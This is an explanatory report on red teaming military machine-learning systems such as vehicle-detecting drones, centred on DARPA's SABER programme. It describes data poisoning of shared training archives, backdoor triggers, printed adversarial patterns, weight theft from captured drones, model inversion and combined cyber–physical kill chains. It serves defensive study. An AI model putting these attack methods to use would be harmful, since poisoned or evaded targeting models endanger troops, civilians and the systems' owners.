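# Continuous red teaming of military machine-learning systems and defences against data poisoning

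## Where an adversary can reach a military machine-learning system

In machine learning, a program derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The result is a model, a mathematical function that uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input such as a photograph into an output such as "truck, upper left". Armed forces use models to find vehicles in aerial video, steer drones and ground robots, and search through intelligence. An opponent who can influence the examples, the weights or the input can change the output, sometimes without breaking into any computer. Red teaming, in which a team plays the opponent to find weaknesses before a real one does, therefore starts by identifying where an opponent could reach the system.

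Militaries already use several kinds of machine-learning system. At African Lion, a US-led exercise in Morocco in May 2026, staff worked with Project Maven, a Pentagon system that sifts battlefield data and helps commanders choose targets. According to CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026), operators question Maven in plain English through Claude, Anthropic's language model. A ground vehicle at the exercise drove itself to points that a remote operator picked on a laptop, while the operator kept control of its machine gun. In Ukraine, machine vision lets drones navigate without satellites by comparing the ground below with stored maps. It also detects vehicles and soldiers, and it keeps tracking a target during the final approach even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot. Ukraine's defence ministry, the source for this account in RBC-Ukraine's *Україна розширює застосування ШІ на фронті*,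 says that a person makes the final decision to strike. That is the usual arrangement, but Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, relaying The New York Times, reports that both Russia and Ukraine have used a limited number of fully autonomous attack drones.

Most models that find vehicles and follow targets are discriminative, meaning they classify or measure an input, whereas generative models such as Claude produce text or images. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a discriminative model as one that learns only a decision boundary, such as the line between "truck" and "anything else". Many attacks on such a model work by moving that boundary or by changing an input so that it crosses the boundary.

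### Following one drone's data

A hypothetical small reconnaissance drone uses a colour camera and a thermal camera to find vehicles. It carries a discriminative model on board, and its unit retrains the model every month on imagery from the drone's own missions. The drone's parts are ordinary. SABER is a programme to build a military AI red team, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), DARPA told bidders to expect drones with these two kinds of camera and a small discriminative model.

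During training, an optimisation program sets the model's weights. It takes a set *D* of images *x*, each with a correct answer *y*, and searches for the weights *θ* that minimise the average error of the model *f* on *D*. During inference, the drone uses the finished model to compute *f(x)* for a new image while *θ* stays fixed. Retraining repeats the search with newer data to find new weights. The pipeline is the whole chain from the first recorded image to the model's output in flight. Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, drew such a pipeline for prospective bidders and marked eight points where an opponent could intervene.

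An adversary can first reach the system during data collection. The drone films roads and tree lines on the adversary's side of the front, and the adversary has much influence over what stands there. It can therefore arrange a scene so that misleading pictures end up in the training data. Bastian marked this as one of the points of access, along with the sensor itself and the feed that carries its images to the database. Camouflage and decoys are old tricks, but retraining can extend their effect beyond a single mission. A decoy that enters the training set as a real tank can affect every drone that receives next month's model.

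The images then go into storage, where people draw a box around each vehicle and name its type. The training program treats these labels as the correct answers *y* and cannot check them independently. An opponent with access to the database could alter the images or the labels. DARPA's programme announcement, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), gives an example in which an intruder manipulates the stored data so that the retrained model performs worse in one environment but still performs well on test ranges. A unit that tested the model only on a range would not detect the problem.

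During training, the code and the weights are exposed. Vassilev and colleagues point out that training code often relies on third-party open-source libraries, and that organisations increasingly start from a model someone else has trained. An adversary can introduce harmful behaviour by either route, even if every image in the database is genuine.

Next the unit packages the new weights and sends them to its drones. Someone with access to the update channel could replace the weights with a different file. The drones then carry the weights over hostile territory on every mission, and an opponent who recovers a crashed drone may recover the weights too.

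In flight, the model processes one camera frame after another. An opponent can then alter the scene, for instance with a printed pattern on the roof of a truck, or alter the signal between camera and model. The model's output appears on the operator's screen as a box with a label and usually a confidence score. Yurii Myronenko, inspector general at Ukraine's defence ministry, told UNITED24 Media that the software detects a target and recommends engagement, and the operator decides.

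An operator who checks the model's detections is more likely to catch false alarms than misses. If the model marks a tractor as a tank, the operator can look at the picture and overrule it. But when the model misses a tank, no box appears, and a busy operator has no particular reason to look at that patch of forest. A study of attacks on military AI by RAND, a US policy research institute, centred on such misses. Retraining can make the problem worse if the unit keeps mainly the footage in which the model found something, because the vehicles it missed never reach the people who label the data, and the next model has the same weakness.

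### Evasion, poisoning and extraction

Researchers sort attacks by when they happen and what they change. In an evasion attack, which comes after training, the opponent alters the input *x* but not the weights, and gets a wrong output from an otherwise sound model. The effect lasts only while the altered object is in the input. A poisoning attack comes earlier. In data poisoning, the opponent changes the training set *D* so that the owner's training program produces harmful weights, and the harm stays in every copy until someone replaces the model. Vassilev and colleagues use the term "model poisoning" for direct changes to the weights. In an extraction attack, the opponent uses the finished model to work out its weights, its design or the data behind it, without changing the model or the data.

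Some attacks span both training and use. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that the opponent plants during training and later activates by putting a chosen pattern, the trigger, in the input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the input to the deployed system. A corrupted camera feed can also affect both stages if the system retrains on data from its own missions. It is evasion when the model processes the frames in flight, and poisoning if the same frames later enter the training set.

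Extraction leaves the drone working as before, so its owner may never notice it. The opponent can then test patterns on the copied model in advance until one works. Model inversion, a related technique, targets the training data. The attacker adjusts an artificial image until the model assigns it to a class with high confidence, and the resulting image carries traces of the pictures from which the model learned that class. For a military model, those traces may reveal what its owner has photographed and which equipment the owner cares about.

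How much inversion reveals depends on the model. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, attacked image classifiers of three common designs and scored the damage in four ways:

- how accurately a separately trained model recognised the reconstructed images
- how accurately software could guess class names from automatic captions of those images
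- how accurately it could then settle on one name for each class
- how well a substitute model, tuned on the reconstructions, did the original's job

Each score is a percentage *r*, and the overall risk is the weighted sum Σ *ωr*, where the weights *ω* add up to one. The researchers weighted all four scores equally. On a standard set of photographs in ten classes, VGG16 scored above 65%, their threshold for high risk, MobileNetV2 scored between 55% and 65%, and ResNet50 scored below 55%. Ten reconstructed images per class revealed about as much as a hundred. Class names leaked more readily than the information needed to build a good substitute model.

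An opponent who inverted the drone's model could therefore hope to learn which types of vehicle it can recognise and, by elimination, which it cannot. The scores should be treated with some caution, because the researchers chose the thresholds themselves and a classifier that labels a whole picture is simpler than a detector that must also find the vehicle in it. The scores are better evidence that the choice of design matters than of how much a particular drone would leak.

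### How much the opponent knows

The same attack can be easy or nearly impossible depending on what the opponent knows about the model. DARPA planned experiments at four levels of access, which might arise for the example drone as follows.

| Access level | What the opponent has | How it could come about |
|---|---|---|
| White box | Everything, including weights, design and training data | An intruder copies the files at the training centre |
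| Grey box | Part of this, for instance the weights without the training data | Engineers read the memory of a captured drone |
| Black box | Only the model's answers to inputs of the opponent's choice | A captured drone still runs, but its memory stays locked |
| Hidden box | Not even the answers | The opponent knows the drone only from watching it fly |

Sources define "white box", "grey box" and "black box" differently, which can mislead readers. *SoK* (2022), a survey of attacks on the privacy of training data, counts full access to the model as white box, so anyone holding a device that contains the model, such as a captured drone, has white-box access. Vassilev and colleagues also require knowledge of the training data, which makes the same drone a grey-box case. They extend "black box" to attackers who know nothing. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* treats that situation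 as a separate category, which DARPA calls "hidden box", in which the attacker has no parameters or training data and cannot query the model.

The levels in the table are also less fixed than they appear. *SoK* notes that an opponent who can query a black-box model enough times may be able to build a close copy, which then serves as a white-box model. Retraining, by contrast, makes an opponent's knowledge out of date. A drone lost in April yields April's weights, and RAND stresses that attacks are specific to the model. A red team therefore has to measure how well an attack on April's model works against May's.

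Many published success rates come from tests at the top of the table. RAND describes a white-box attack with digital delivery, in which the attacker feeds altered data straight into the model, as the best case for the attacker. Such tests help establish the worst case for the defender, but they give little idea of how often an opponent in the field would succeed. A success rate can therefore be interpreted only alongside the attacker's level of access.

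### What war changes

Companies also face attacks on their models, but a company that runs its model in a data centre can keep the weights there, log queries, notice a customer who sends thousands of odd images, and close the account. A drone's owner loses these protections for the onboard model when the drone is downed and recovered by an opponent. Shumaker and colleagues identify capture as a direct risk to deployed military models because it exposes both design and weights. The opponent is also likely to be a state, with intelligence services, jamming units and engineers who can spend months on one recovered aircraft.

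Training data is scarce in war, so many users rely on the same source. Ukraine's Avengers Labs platform holds 5 million labelled frames from the battlefield, and its operators constantly add more. The defence ministry says private companies could not gather a set of similar size and quality, Interfax-Ukraine reports in *Українські оборонні компанії тренуватимуть власний ШІ на платформі Avengers Labs*. A detection system trained on these frames analyses more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and, by the ministry's own count, finds 70% of enemy targets in real time. About 30 Ukrainian companies already use the archive, and up to 12 British ones are to join them, according to Fakti.bg. An adversary who manipulated such an archive could affect the products of dozens of firms.

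The companies work inside a closed computing environment and cannot download the raw footage, which makes theft harder. However, a company without direct access to the whole archive cannot search all of it for tampering and has to rely on the ministry's checks. The owner also has a reason to keep doubtful material, because footage of a rare air-defence vehicle under fire is much harder to replace than street photographs, which a commercial developer can discard and collect again.

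Jamming is another difference. Russian forces jam satellite navigation, control channels and data links, and UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* identifies this as one of the main reasons for putting AI on board drones. A model that must work without a link has to travel on the drone, where the opponent can capture it. When the link fails, the operator may also lose the ability to check what the drone does. An expert quoted by UNN warns that a system error on a drone flying a long distance on its own could endanger friendly forces or civilians.

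War also makes the attacker's work harder. Most laboratory studies assume that the attacker has exact control of the input and unrestricted access to the weights. On a battlefield the light and weather change, the drone and its target move, and a printed pattern that works at one distance or angle may fail at another. The attacker also has to get the pattern, signal or altered file into place while someone tries to stop this. For these reasons DARPA treats the laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve, and considers it an open question whether attacks in the field come near that bound.

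## What an AI red team is and who belongs on it

An AI red team acts as an adversary and attacks the machine-learning parts of a system. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own troops and red ones for the enemy. During the Cold War, RAND ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency, the US signals intelligence service, applied the idea to computers by having independent evaluators attack classified systems.

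A search for mistakes meets the definition only if the team decides which opponent it is playing, what that opponent wants and how much it knows about the model. The attack must aim to change the model's output or extract what it has learned, though the route can be a painted roof, a radio signal or a stolen password. The exercise must also give the owner results that help remove weaknesses or at least plan around them.

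Official usage is looser. *AI Red Teaming*, published by the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". This definition leaves out the adversary and requires an outsider. Taken literally, it covers a university that counts a chatbot's wrong answers, but not a Pentagon team that attacks a Pentagon drone. The adversary matters more than the outsider, because red teaming without an adversary differs little from the testing that engineers do anyway. People disagree about whether the team should come from outside, which is a question of staffing.

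### How it differs from ordinary testing

A benchmark is a fixed set of inputs with known answers, and the score is the model's average performance on them. In the notation of the example drone, a tester estimates the average error of *f(x)* over images *x* that resemble those the drone will see. A red team instead takes an image *x* and searches the alterations the adversary could make for the version *x′* that causes the worst error. The two results can differ widely. A detector that finds 95 of 100 trucks in a benchmark might find none of them once each has a certain pattern on its roof, and the score would not reveal this if the benchmark contained no such pattern.

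Benchmarks have the advantage that two testers will get the same score. A red team's result depends on its skill and the time it had, so a team that finds no flaws has not shown that the system has none. The two methods work best together, and *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends red teaming before deployment to cover what the Pentagon's benchmarks miss.

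In developmental testing, engineers check a system against written requirements while they build it. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, concludes that such tests can expose an attack if it pushes performance below the required range. They are of little use against a backdoor, because nobody can test every possible trigger. The study therefore assigns red teams to look for new attacks and testers to then check the system against each attack that a test can detect. For backdoors, the testers simulate an attack, make the model fail on purpose and check whether the system's monitor detects the failure.

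Prompting a chatbot to try to get incorrect or harmful answers is one red-teaming technique among several, but it is the only one many people know. Within a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, organisers at DEF CON, a hacker conference, used it in what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise. The technique does not work on most battlefield models, such as vehicle detectors, because they take no prompts. Even with a chatbot, a harmful answer may not be a weakness an opponent could use. Critics of this research point out that testers often coax a chatbot into giving forbidden information without checking whether a web search would supply it. Prompting becomes red teaming when the tester plays a plausible opponent with a goal.

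### Cyber red teams and AI red teams

A cyber red team breaks into networks and software the way an intruder would. Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, compared the two kinds of team using 69 papers on cyber red teaming and 99 on AI red teaming, which an earlier review had collected. They checked which stages of an engagement the papers mentioned: agreeing on scope and rules with the system's owner, scanning the system, analysing its vulnerabilities and exploiting them. None of the AI papers reported the first three stages or the exploitation of ordinary software. All of them described an attack on an AI component, which none of the cyber papers did.

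Some of this contrast probably comes from how the papers were selected, since only papers that attack a model count as AI red teaming. The selection also leaves out unpublished work, and military teams publish little. Still, it is striking that 99 papers include nothing from the early stages, when a team would find out how likely an opponent is to obtain the example drone's weights.

Sinha and colleagues propose to treat AI red teaming as a specialised branch of cyber red teaming. They argue that attackers take the easiest way in, whether through a model or a login page. Components that are safe individually can also fail in combination, so two separate teams could each approve their half of a vulnerable system. Opponents of merging the two fields hold that AI is fundamentally different from other software. They want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate bounty programmes,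 and they fear that cyber procedures would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast.

The opponents have a point about repairs. A programmer can often fix a software vulnerability by changing a few lines of code, but researchers have known for more than a decade that small changes to an image can fool a classifier and have made little progress against the problem. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber specialists also face flaws they can't fix, such as Spectre, a class of vulnerabilities in modern processors. The specialists manage these flaws by blocking known exploits, making attacks harder and adding layers of defence, and an AI red team could recommend the same.

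This is a good reason to share institutions, but the methods may need more adjustment. Majumdar and colleagues, who also want to borrow from cybersecurity, concede that its practices may not transfer to systems that behave probabilistically. Unlike a stolen password, a printed pattern works only some of the time, so the team has to repeat the attack many times before it can report a success rate.

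AI red teams could more easily adopt the agreement that cyber red teams make with a system's owner. The owner states which opponent to imitate, what is off limits and what legal protection the team has. The team keeps to those limits, demonstrates any flaw it finds and reports it, and then both work on a remedy. AI researchers have often skipped the reporting, and the same flaw can then turn up elsewhere. One group did tell OpenAI about a way to extract training data from its model, and OpenAI patched it, but Google later released models with the same vulnerability.

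### Cases at the edge of the definition

Suppose fog on the drone's lens makes the model miss vehicles. The National Academies would class this as "AI corruption", which they define to include accidents as well as attacks. The team is red teaming when it tests how an opponent who knows about this weakness could exploit it, for example by moving tanks on foggy mornings or laying smoke. Just measuring how many vehicles the model misses is not red teaming, because nobody chose the fog, and ordinary tests in bad weather should find the problem.

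An intruder who uses stolen login details to replace the drone's weights has carried out what looks like an ordinary break-in, but the case falls within the definition because the model is the target. This may be the most important case, since the National Academies consider cyber access the most likely way for an adversary to reach a military AI system. A cyber red team might stop once it has shown that it can overwrite the weights, whereas an AI red team would go on to find out whether an altered model could pass the unit's acceptance tests and how many vehicles it could miss before anyone became suspicious.

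AI can also be the attacker's tool. The Army Cyber Institute at the US Military Academy at West Point is developing software agents that learn by trial and error how to operate in a network, according to *Army Cyber Researchers Develop AI Red Teaming Capabilities*, from AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists. Using such agents to probe an ordinary network is cyber red teaming, however advanced the agents are. It would be AI red teaming if they attacked a server used to train a model.

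The hardest case is an exercise that the Pentagon itself calls red teaming. Its Chief Digital and AI Office completed the exercise, on language models in military medicine, in autumn 2024, according to the Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). The non-profit Humane Intelligence organised the crowd. DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare* (2025), citing officials, reports that more than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts volunteered. They tried out three well-known models, whose names the organisers hid, as a tool for summarising clinical notes and as a chatbot for medical advice. The organisers asked for realistic situations with fictional patients. The volunteers produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases, some related to demographics.

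The figure of 800 is hard to interpret because officials disclosed little about the findings. Without the number of conversations or a ranking by severity, it does not show how often the models failed or how badly. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, which appeared in November 2025, still described the study as unpublished.

The volunteers also did not play an opponent. They acted much as they would at work, and so did the participants in a civilian workshop for *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior*. The workshop's organisers asked them to leave out adversarial commands that would not occur in real care. Under the definition used here, both exercises are evaluations by expert users. These are valuable because a doctor may notice advice that suits a young man but harms an elderly woman, which an attacker might never look for.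 The pilot would have been red teaming if some volunteers had played, for example, a hostile intelligence service that had inserted false entries into patient records.

Because of this distinction, a commander who hears that a system has been red-teamed should ask whether anyone attacked it. The office planned a playbook to help other parts of the Pentagon set up their own crowdsourced red teaming, and it had already held a public bounty for finding bias in chatbots, described in Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024).

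### What each specialist adds

A machine-learning specialist can attack a model that the team has never seen. *Evaluating the Resiliency of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Bastian, 2022) describes a test of this on face recognition. The simulated attacker knew nothing about the deployed model, which used the ResNet50 design, and trained a substitute with a different design, DenseNet121, on different pictures. The attacker then calculated small changes to images that misled the substitute, and fed the altered images to the deployed model. Across 100,000 pairs of images, the deployed model's ability to match faces dropped substantially. The test favoured the attacker because both sets of pictures came from the same collection, and few opponents would have access to part of the drone unit's archive. Even so, a team without this specialist might have assumed that a model is safe if outsiders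 cannot inspect it.

The cyber specialist examines the software around the model. Researchers at the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, who have red-teamed machine learning, point out that popular libraries such as TensorFlow and PyTorch contain vulnerabilities, like any other code. An intruder could exploit one to reach a model without knowing much about how the model works. A team without this specialist has to assume it could get the access its attacks require, so the owner cannot tell whether to spend money on a more robust model or a better-protected server.

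An electronic-warfare specialist knows which transmitters an opponent has, how far they reach and which of the drone's signals they can disturb. If jamming cuts the video link, the operator might no longer be able to overrule a false detection. A team that tests the model indoors over a good connection will miss this combination.

An operator who knows the mission can tell the team which errors matter. The drone's success rate counts a missed supply truck and a missed air-defence vehicle equally, although the unit could lose its next aircraft if the drone misses the air-defence vehicle. Bastian considers close contact with the people who run the mission necessary. He adds that not every AI system has a serious problem with adversaries, so an operator can also spare the team some work.

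One of Bastian's examples, from influence operations, shows why such advice matters. Software reads public posts to help analysts judge the mood of a population, and an opponent can garble the words so that the software misreads them. Bastian reported that checking the data, for instance for spelling, reduced the attacks by 74%, and that training the model on garbled examples reduced them by 83%. Only someone who works with the results can judge whether the remaining attacks would change a decision.

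### From one officer's proposal to the Army's tools

In 2021 Rena DeHenre, a US Air Force intelligence officer, finished a fellowship at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, where she had studied attacks on machine learning. She asked which organisation she could join to help defend the service's algorithms. Lieutenant General Mary O'Brien, who oversaw intelligence and cyber operations on the Air Force staff, told her the Air Force had none. O'Brien recounted this at a conference covered in Defense One's *Vulnerabilities May Slow Air Force’s Adoption of Artificial Intelligence*, and complained that people assumed an algorithm faced no threat once the service had developed it.

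That September, DeHenre published a proposal for a Pentagon AI red team that would assess the department's algorithms, demonstrate attacks on them and recommend remedies. The team would also be the single point of contact for laboratories, universities and allies working on the subject. She cited the National Security Commission on AI, an expert body that advised the US government. It had found that decision makers gave attacks on machine learning too little priority and that the Pentagon lacked technical talent. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, then the Pentagon's central AI office, had formed a team that year to probe ready-made models for weaknesses. DeHenre proposed a wider task for her team, with experienced operators working beside the engineers and judging how an attack would affect an operation.

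The Army Cyber Institute has since done some of this work. Bastian, who later presented the SABER programme to bidders, led its data science division. His group helped with red teaming for TITAN, an Army intelligence and targeting system, and then began advising Project Linchpin, the Army's pipeline for developing and delivering AI. It also developed PROTECT, a platform on which users run simulated attacks against their own models and receive a report on the weaknesses. Such a tool lets people with less training repeat known attacks, but someone still has to determine which of those attacks an opponent could carry out.

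The institute is a research body funded mostly by other organisations, and it had no large pool of trained testers. Bastian told AFCEA that the Army Threat System Management Office, which normally does the Army's red teaming, had never done it against AI. He expected the necessary capabilities to take another couple of years, because test engineers first needed training and easy-to-use tools. DARPA is working on the same problem through SABER, which AFCEA reports is also meant to supply its red team with training, tools and techniques.

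### Soldiers, laboratories or contractors

DeHenre wanted the Pentagon to lead, task and staff its AI red team because, in her view, some parts of warfare are not for outsiders. Defense One reported that she said the team must come from military ranks, which is stricter than what she wrote. She expected the team to rely heavily on researchers and industry at first, and thought the Pentagon might have to hire machine-learning experts on contract until its own people had learned the work. She imagined that selection for the team would eventually resemble that for the Air Force Weapons School, which trains the service's elite instructors.

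So far, outsiders have done much of the work. Humane Intelligence organised the medical pilot, and two software firms, ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, ran the bias bounty. National laboratories also have their own experts. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, extends the idea beyond the armed forces in *Creating an AI Red Team to Protect Critical Infrastructure*.

Each arrangement has a weakness. Officers know the mission and can see classified plans, but they change posts every few years and may leave just as they become good at the work. Laboratories have the engineers but little authority to make a programme office fix what they find. A contractor can start quickly but may hesitate to embarrass a customer or business partner. Commercial products are hard for any team to assess when the supplier keeps the model secret, as Bastian noted.

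CISA's insistence on a third party reflects a reasonable concern that developers are poorly placed to attack their own work. The team therefore needs to be independent of the developer, and a military team can be if it reports to someone other than the office buying the system. DeHenre's plan to start with outside experts and build up permanent staff therefore seems the most practical, although she offered no comparison of teams to support it. The plan would need an institution that keeps its staff, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, points out in DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* that the Pentagon recently halved its operational test office.

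In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) recommend that government and industry share the red teaming of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which US government offices increasingly use. The government would lead exercises in which teams from the intelligence agencies attack the infrastructure behind these models, while private machine-learning security companies try to poison the models themselves. These exercises would follow the pattern of Eligible Receiver 97, in which National Security Agency staff posed as a hostile state and broke into Pentagon networks with publicly available tools. Banerjee and Aarne want the government to lead because an outage costs a company revenue at once, whereas hidden tampering gets much less attention.

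The division of labour suits the skills of both groups, but it could miss attacks that combine network intrusion with data poisoning. In the scenario that opens *AI Integrity*, Chinese operatives steal engineers' credentials at an AI company and study how it filters its training data. They then fill public code repositories with poisoned material that passes the filters, and the company trains its next model on it. If the agencies tested only the network and the private companies tested only the data, neither would reproduce this attack. To reproduce it, the exercise would have to let one group use what the other had found.

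### The organisation around the model

A team with all the right specialists can still examine too little. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teaming now focuses too narrowly on finding flaws in models, mainly generative ones, and neglects the people, incentives and procedures around them. They want red teams to examine the whole life of a system, from the first idea to retirement, as well as the model. At the start, a team would ask whether the task needs AI at all and what the owners could never allow the system to do. Once the system is in use, the team would check whether a flood of false alarms has led staff to ignore warnings. It would also follow up its findings to make sure that people act on them and the exercise is not just for show.

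For the example drone, this raises questions that no attack on the model would answer. A red team should know who decides which footage the unit keeps for retraining and what that person looks for. It should also know whether the unit can return to last month's model on its own if an operator distrusts the new one, or has to wait for a headquarters to approve the change.

Majumdar and colleagues draw on systems theory and experience in cybersecurity, but they do not measure how many failures begin in organisations. They also stretch the term "red teaming" by rejecting the view that it is strictly adversarial and by including ethicists and policy experts on the team. A team that must also review regulations and values has less time to act as the enemy. A military red team could keep the useful part of the proposal by examining the organisation as an opponent would. It would then study false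 alarms because an opponent could deliberately cause them until the operators switched the detector off.

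## How a combined red team attacks a whole system: DARPA's SABER programme

SABER is the most fully documented public plan for a red team that combines machine-learning, cyber, electronic-warfare and operational skills. It is based on the Pentagon's established procedure for testing cybersecurity. In that procedure, testers work out what protection a system needs and where an attacker could reach it, then look for vulnerabilities with the developer. The procedure continues with an adversarial test during development, a joint penetration assessment and, finally, a round in which the red team plays the enemy.

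In his slides for bidders, Bastian argued that AI security had counterparts only for the first half of this procedure, and that even these were largely conceptual. He added that the Pentagon had no testing ground for AI red teams, no adequate tools and no proper guidelines for certifying such a team. He concluded that operational AI red teaming did not exist. That may be slightly too strong, since his own group at West Point had already helped with red teaming for TITAN, but nobody had published a method that other teams could repeat, and SABER is meant to produce one.

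### What laboratory attacks take for granted

In the programme announcement, Bastian objected that a real opponent has to obtain the model's weights and get the altered input to the model, and that most published work skips both steps. Researchers also tend to test single images, whereas a pattern used in the field has to work in enough frames of video from a moving camera to matter.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a pattern fools a drone's model in 95% of laboratory trials. An opponent has a 30% chance of obtaining the model's weights and, if it does, a 50% chance of getting the pattern onto the right vehicles. Once there, the pattern works on 60% of the drone's approaches. The chance that the whole attack succeeds on a given approach is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 9%.

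Laboratory results are an upper bound in this sense only for one attack by one route. An opponent who fails to steal the weights can train a substitute model or bribe a technician, and can try again next month. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), a statement that introduced the programme, Bastian said that researchers had not fully explored how an adversary could combine different weaknesses to cause real harm. Laboratory work could therefore understate the danger of several attacks together.

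According to *SABER*, DARPA's official page for the programme, no one has practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, and the security risks of battlefield AI remain largely unknown. Without public measurements of those risks, a commander has no good reason either to trust the drone's model or to ground the drone.

### Effects, vectors and kill chains

SABER distinguishes attack effects from attack vectors. An attack effect is a change in the model's output that degrades or stops the system's operation, and an attack vector is the route by which the opponent causes that effect. For example, a drone missing tanks is an effect that an opponent could cause through a poisoned database, a replaced weights file, a pattern on a roof or a disturbed camera. Closing one of these routes does not rule out the effect, because the opponent could still use another.

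The programme sorts attack vectors into four kinds: physical, adversarial AI, cyber and electronic warfare (PACE). With a physical vector, the opponent changes the scene in front of the sensor. Bastian gave bidders the example of a glare-free printing material that reproduces colours accurately, which would help a printed pattern hold up better outdoors. He also listed light projection as a useful technology. Electronic warfare uses emitted energy to affect the sensor from a distance. A subtle disturbance across several parts of the spectrum could affect the model much as small, calculated changes to an image do.

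Cyber vectors reach the stored data, the weights or the sensors through networks and software. In adversarial AI, an attacker uses knowledge of how models learn and calculates an input that the model will get wrong. Outside a laboratory, this usually requires one of the other vectors as well, because someone has to print the calculated pattern, project it or feed it into the system.

The AI kill chain is the sequence of steps, along one or more vectors, that ends in the effect. An attack on the example drone might begin when the opponent recovers a crashed aircraft and reads the model's weights from its memory. Engineers use those weights to calculate a pattern, which a crew prints and fixes to the roofs of its trucks. The effect occurs when the next drone flies over and its model doesn't mark the trucks. The chain breaks if any step fails, for instance because the drone's unit has retrained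 the model.

This chain uses two of the eight points of attack that Bastian marked on a drone's pipeline, by extracting information about the model and placing a pattern in its view. Bastian argued that academic researchers had mostly ignored the full pipeline and that no one had joined all four kinds of attack vector into chains that a red team could use.

### Which attacks count

An attack is in scope for SABER if it affects the AI, whatever vector the team uses. Ordinary cyber and electronic-warfare effects are out of scope, even if the attacker uses AI to produce them. Bastian illustrated the rule with three cases in the announcement, and DARPA covered others in its answers to bidders.

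| What the red team does | In scope? |
|---|---|
| Breaks in and copies the weights to prepare a better attack on the model | Yes |
| Breaks in and changes the weights or the sensor input so that the vehicle steers wrongly | Yes |
| Tampers with the software environment in which the model runs | Yes |
| Takes over the steering directly, without touching the AI | No |
| Launches a cyberattack on the command-and-control nodes | No |
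| Uses AI to carry out an ordinary cyberattack | No |

One bidder asked about an attack that leaves the model's output correct by any objective measure but exploits a weakness in the code that receives the output. DARPA accepted this as long as the attack had the intended operational effect, but showed no interest in using a model as a means to a purely cyber effect.

The rule makes sense for a research programme, since the Pentagon already has cyber red teams that can test the steering computer. But an opponent who wants to stop a ground vehicle will take the easiest route, as Sinha and colleagues argued, and that may be to attack the steering or lay a mine. SABER can estimate how much risk the AI adds to a vehicle, but the vehicle's owner would also need an ordinary cyber assessment to know how easily an opponent could stop it.

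### Who builds the tools and who attacks

DARPA divides the red team between contractors and a government team. Several contractors develop attack techniques. Each can specialise, so a company that knows only offensive cyber work could compete alone. Another contractor combines the techniques into a single toolkit, which has to adapt each attack to the system under test and to the conditions in the field. For example, a calculated attack pattern should stay as effective as possible when printed.

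The government team plans the exercises, develops the kill chains and carries out the attacks. It also documents the kill chains for later users and estimates the operational risk. The team may include national laboratories, university research centres with long-term Pentagon ties, and government specialists. The defending side, called the blue team, consists of existing research groups that supply the vehicles and drones and support the experiments.

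This is a practical answer to the staffing question DeHenre raised. Companies contribute specialised tools, while a government team decides how to use them and judges the result. Because the team assesses its own attacks, it has some interest in reporting that they worked. The blue teams know how their systems normally behave and could challenge an inflated result, provided they see the data.

Bastian wanted the toolkit to outlast the exercises. He planned for a software agent that would eventually take a description of a system's pipeline and recommend which techniques to try, so that a team would not have to pick them at random. The agent would update its recommendations using feedback from each experiment. The toolkit would then go to organisations that routinely test systems. DARPA named as intended recipients the Pentagon's operational test office, US Cyber Command and the Army's Threat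 System Management Office, which Bastian said had never red-teamed AI.

### Access has to be earned

SABER's red team must gain its own access to the system it attacks. The announcement rules out starting with database passwords, backdoors in the sensors or a copy of the weights. A bidder asked whether contractors could plant a weakness, for instance by corrupting training images, without also having to gain access. DARPA replied that the team must gain access, either by hacking a sensor or by setting up a pattern in the environment, as well as produce the attack effect.

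The second option gives a team "access" without a break-in, because anyone who can walk up to a road can place something beside it. A team restricted to the physical environment has a much easier first step than one that has to enter a database, but less control over what the model receives.

DARPA also plans to vary how much information the team receives, covering all four levels of access from white box to hidden box. This appears to conflict with the announcement's rule that the team must earn its access, because the organisers would be handing over the weights for a white-box run. Both rules can hold if the runs serve different purposes. A run with given access measures how much damage an attack can do once the opponent is inside, while a run without it also measures how hard it is to get inside. An overall figure that combined the two would be hard to interpret.

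The red team starts with general information about the system and may receive a surrogate system to practise on, although DARPA advised bidders to bring their own. A real opponent would also know something in advance, from captured equipment, trade shows or manufacturers' brochures, so it would be unrealistic to give the red team either no information or complete access. The red team can learn from one experiment to the next, but there is no back-and-forth with the blue team.

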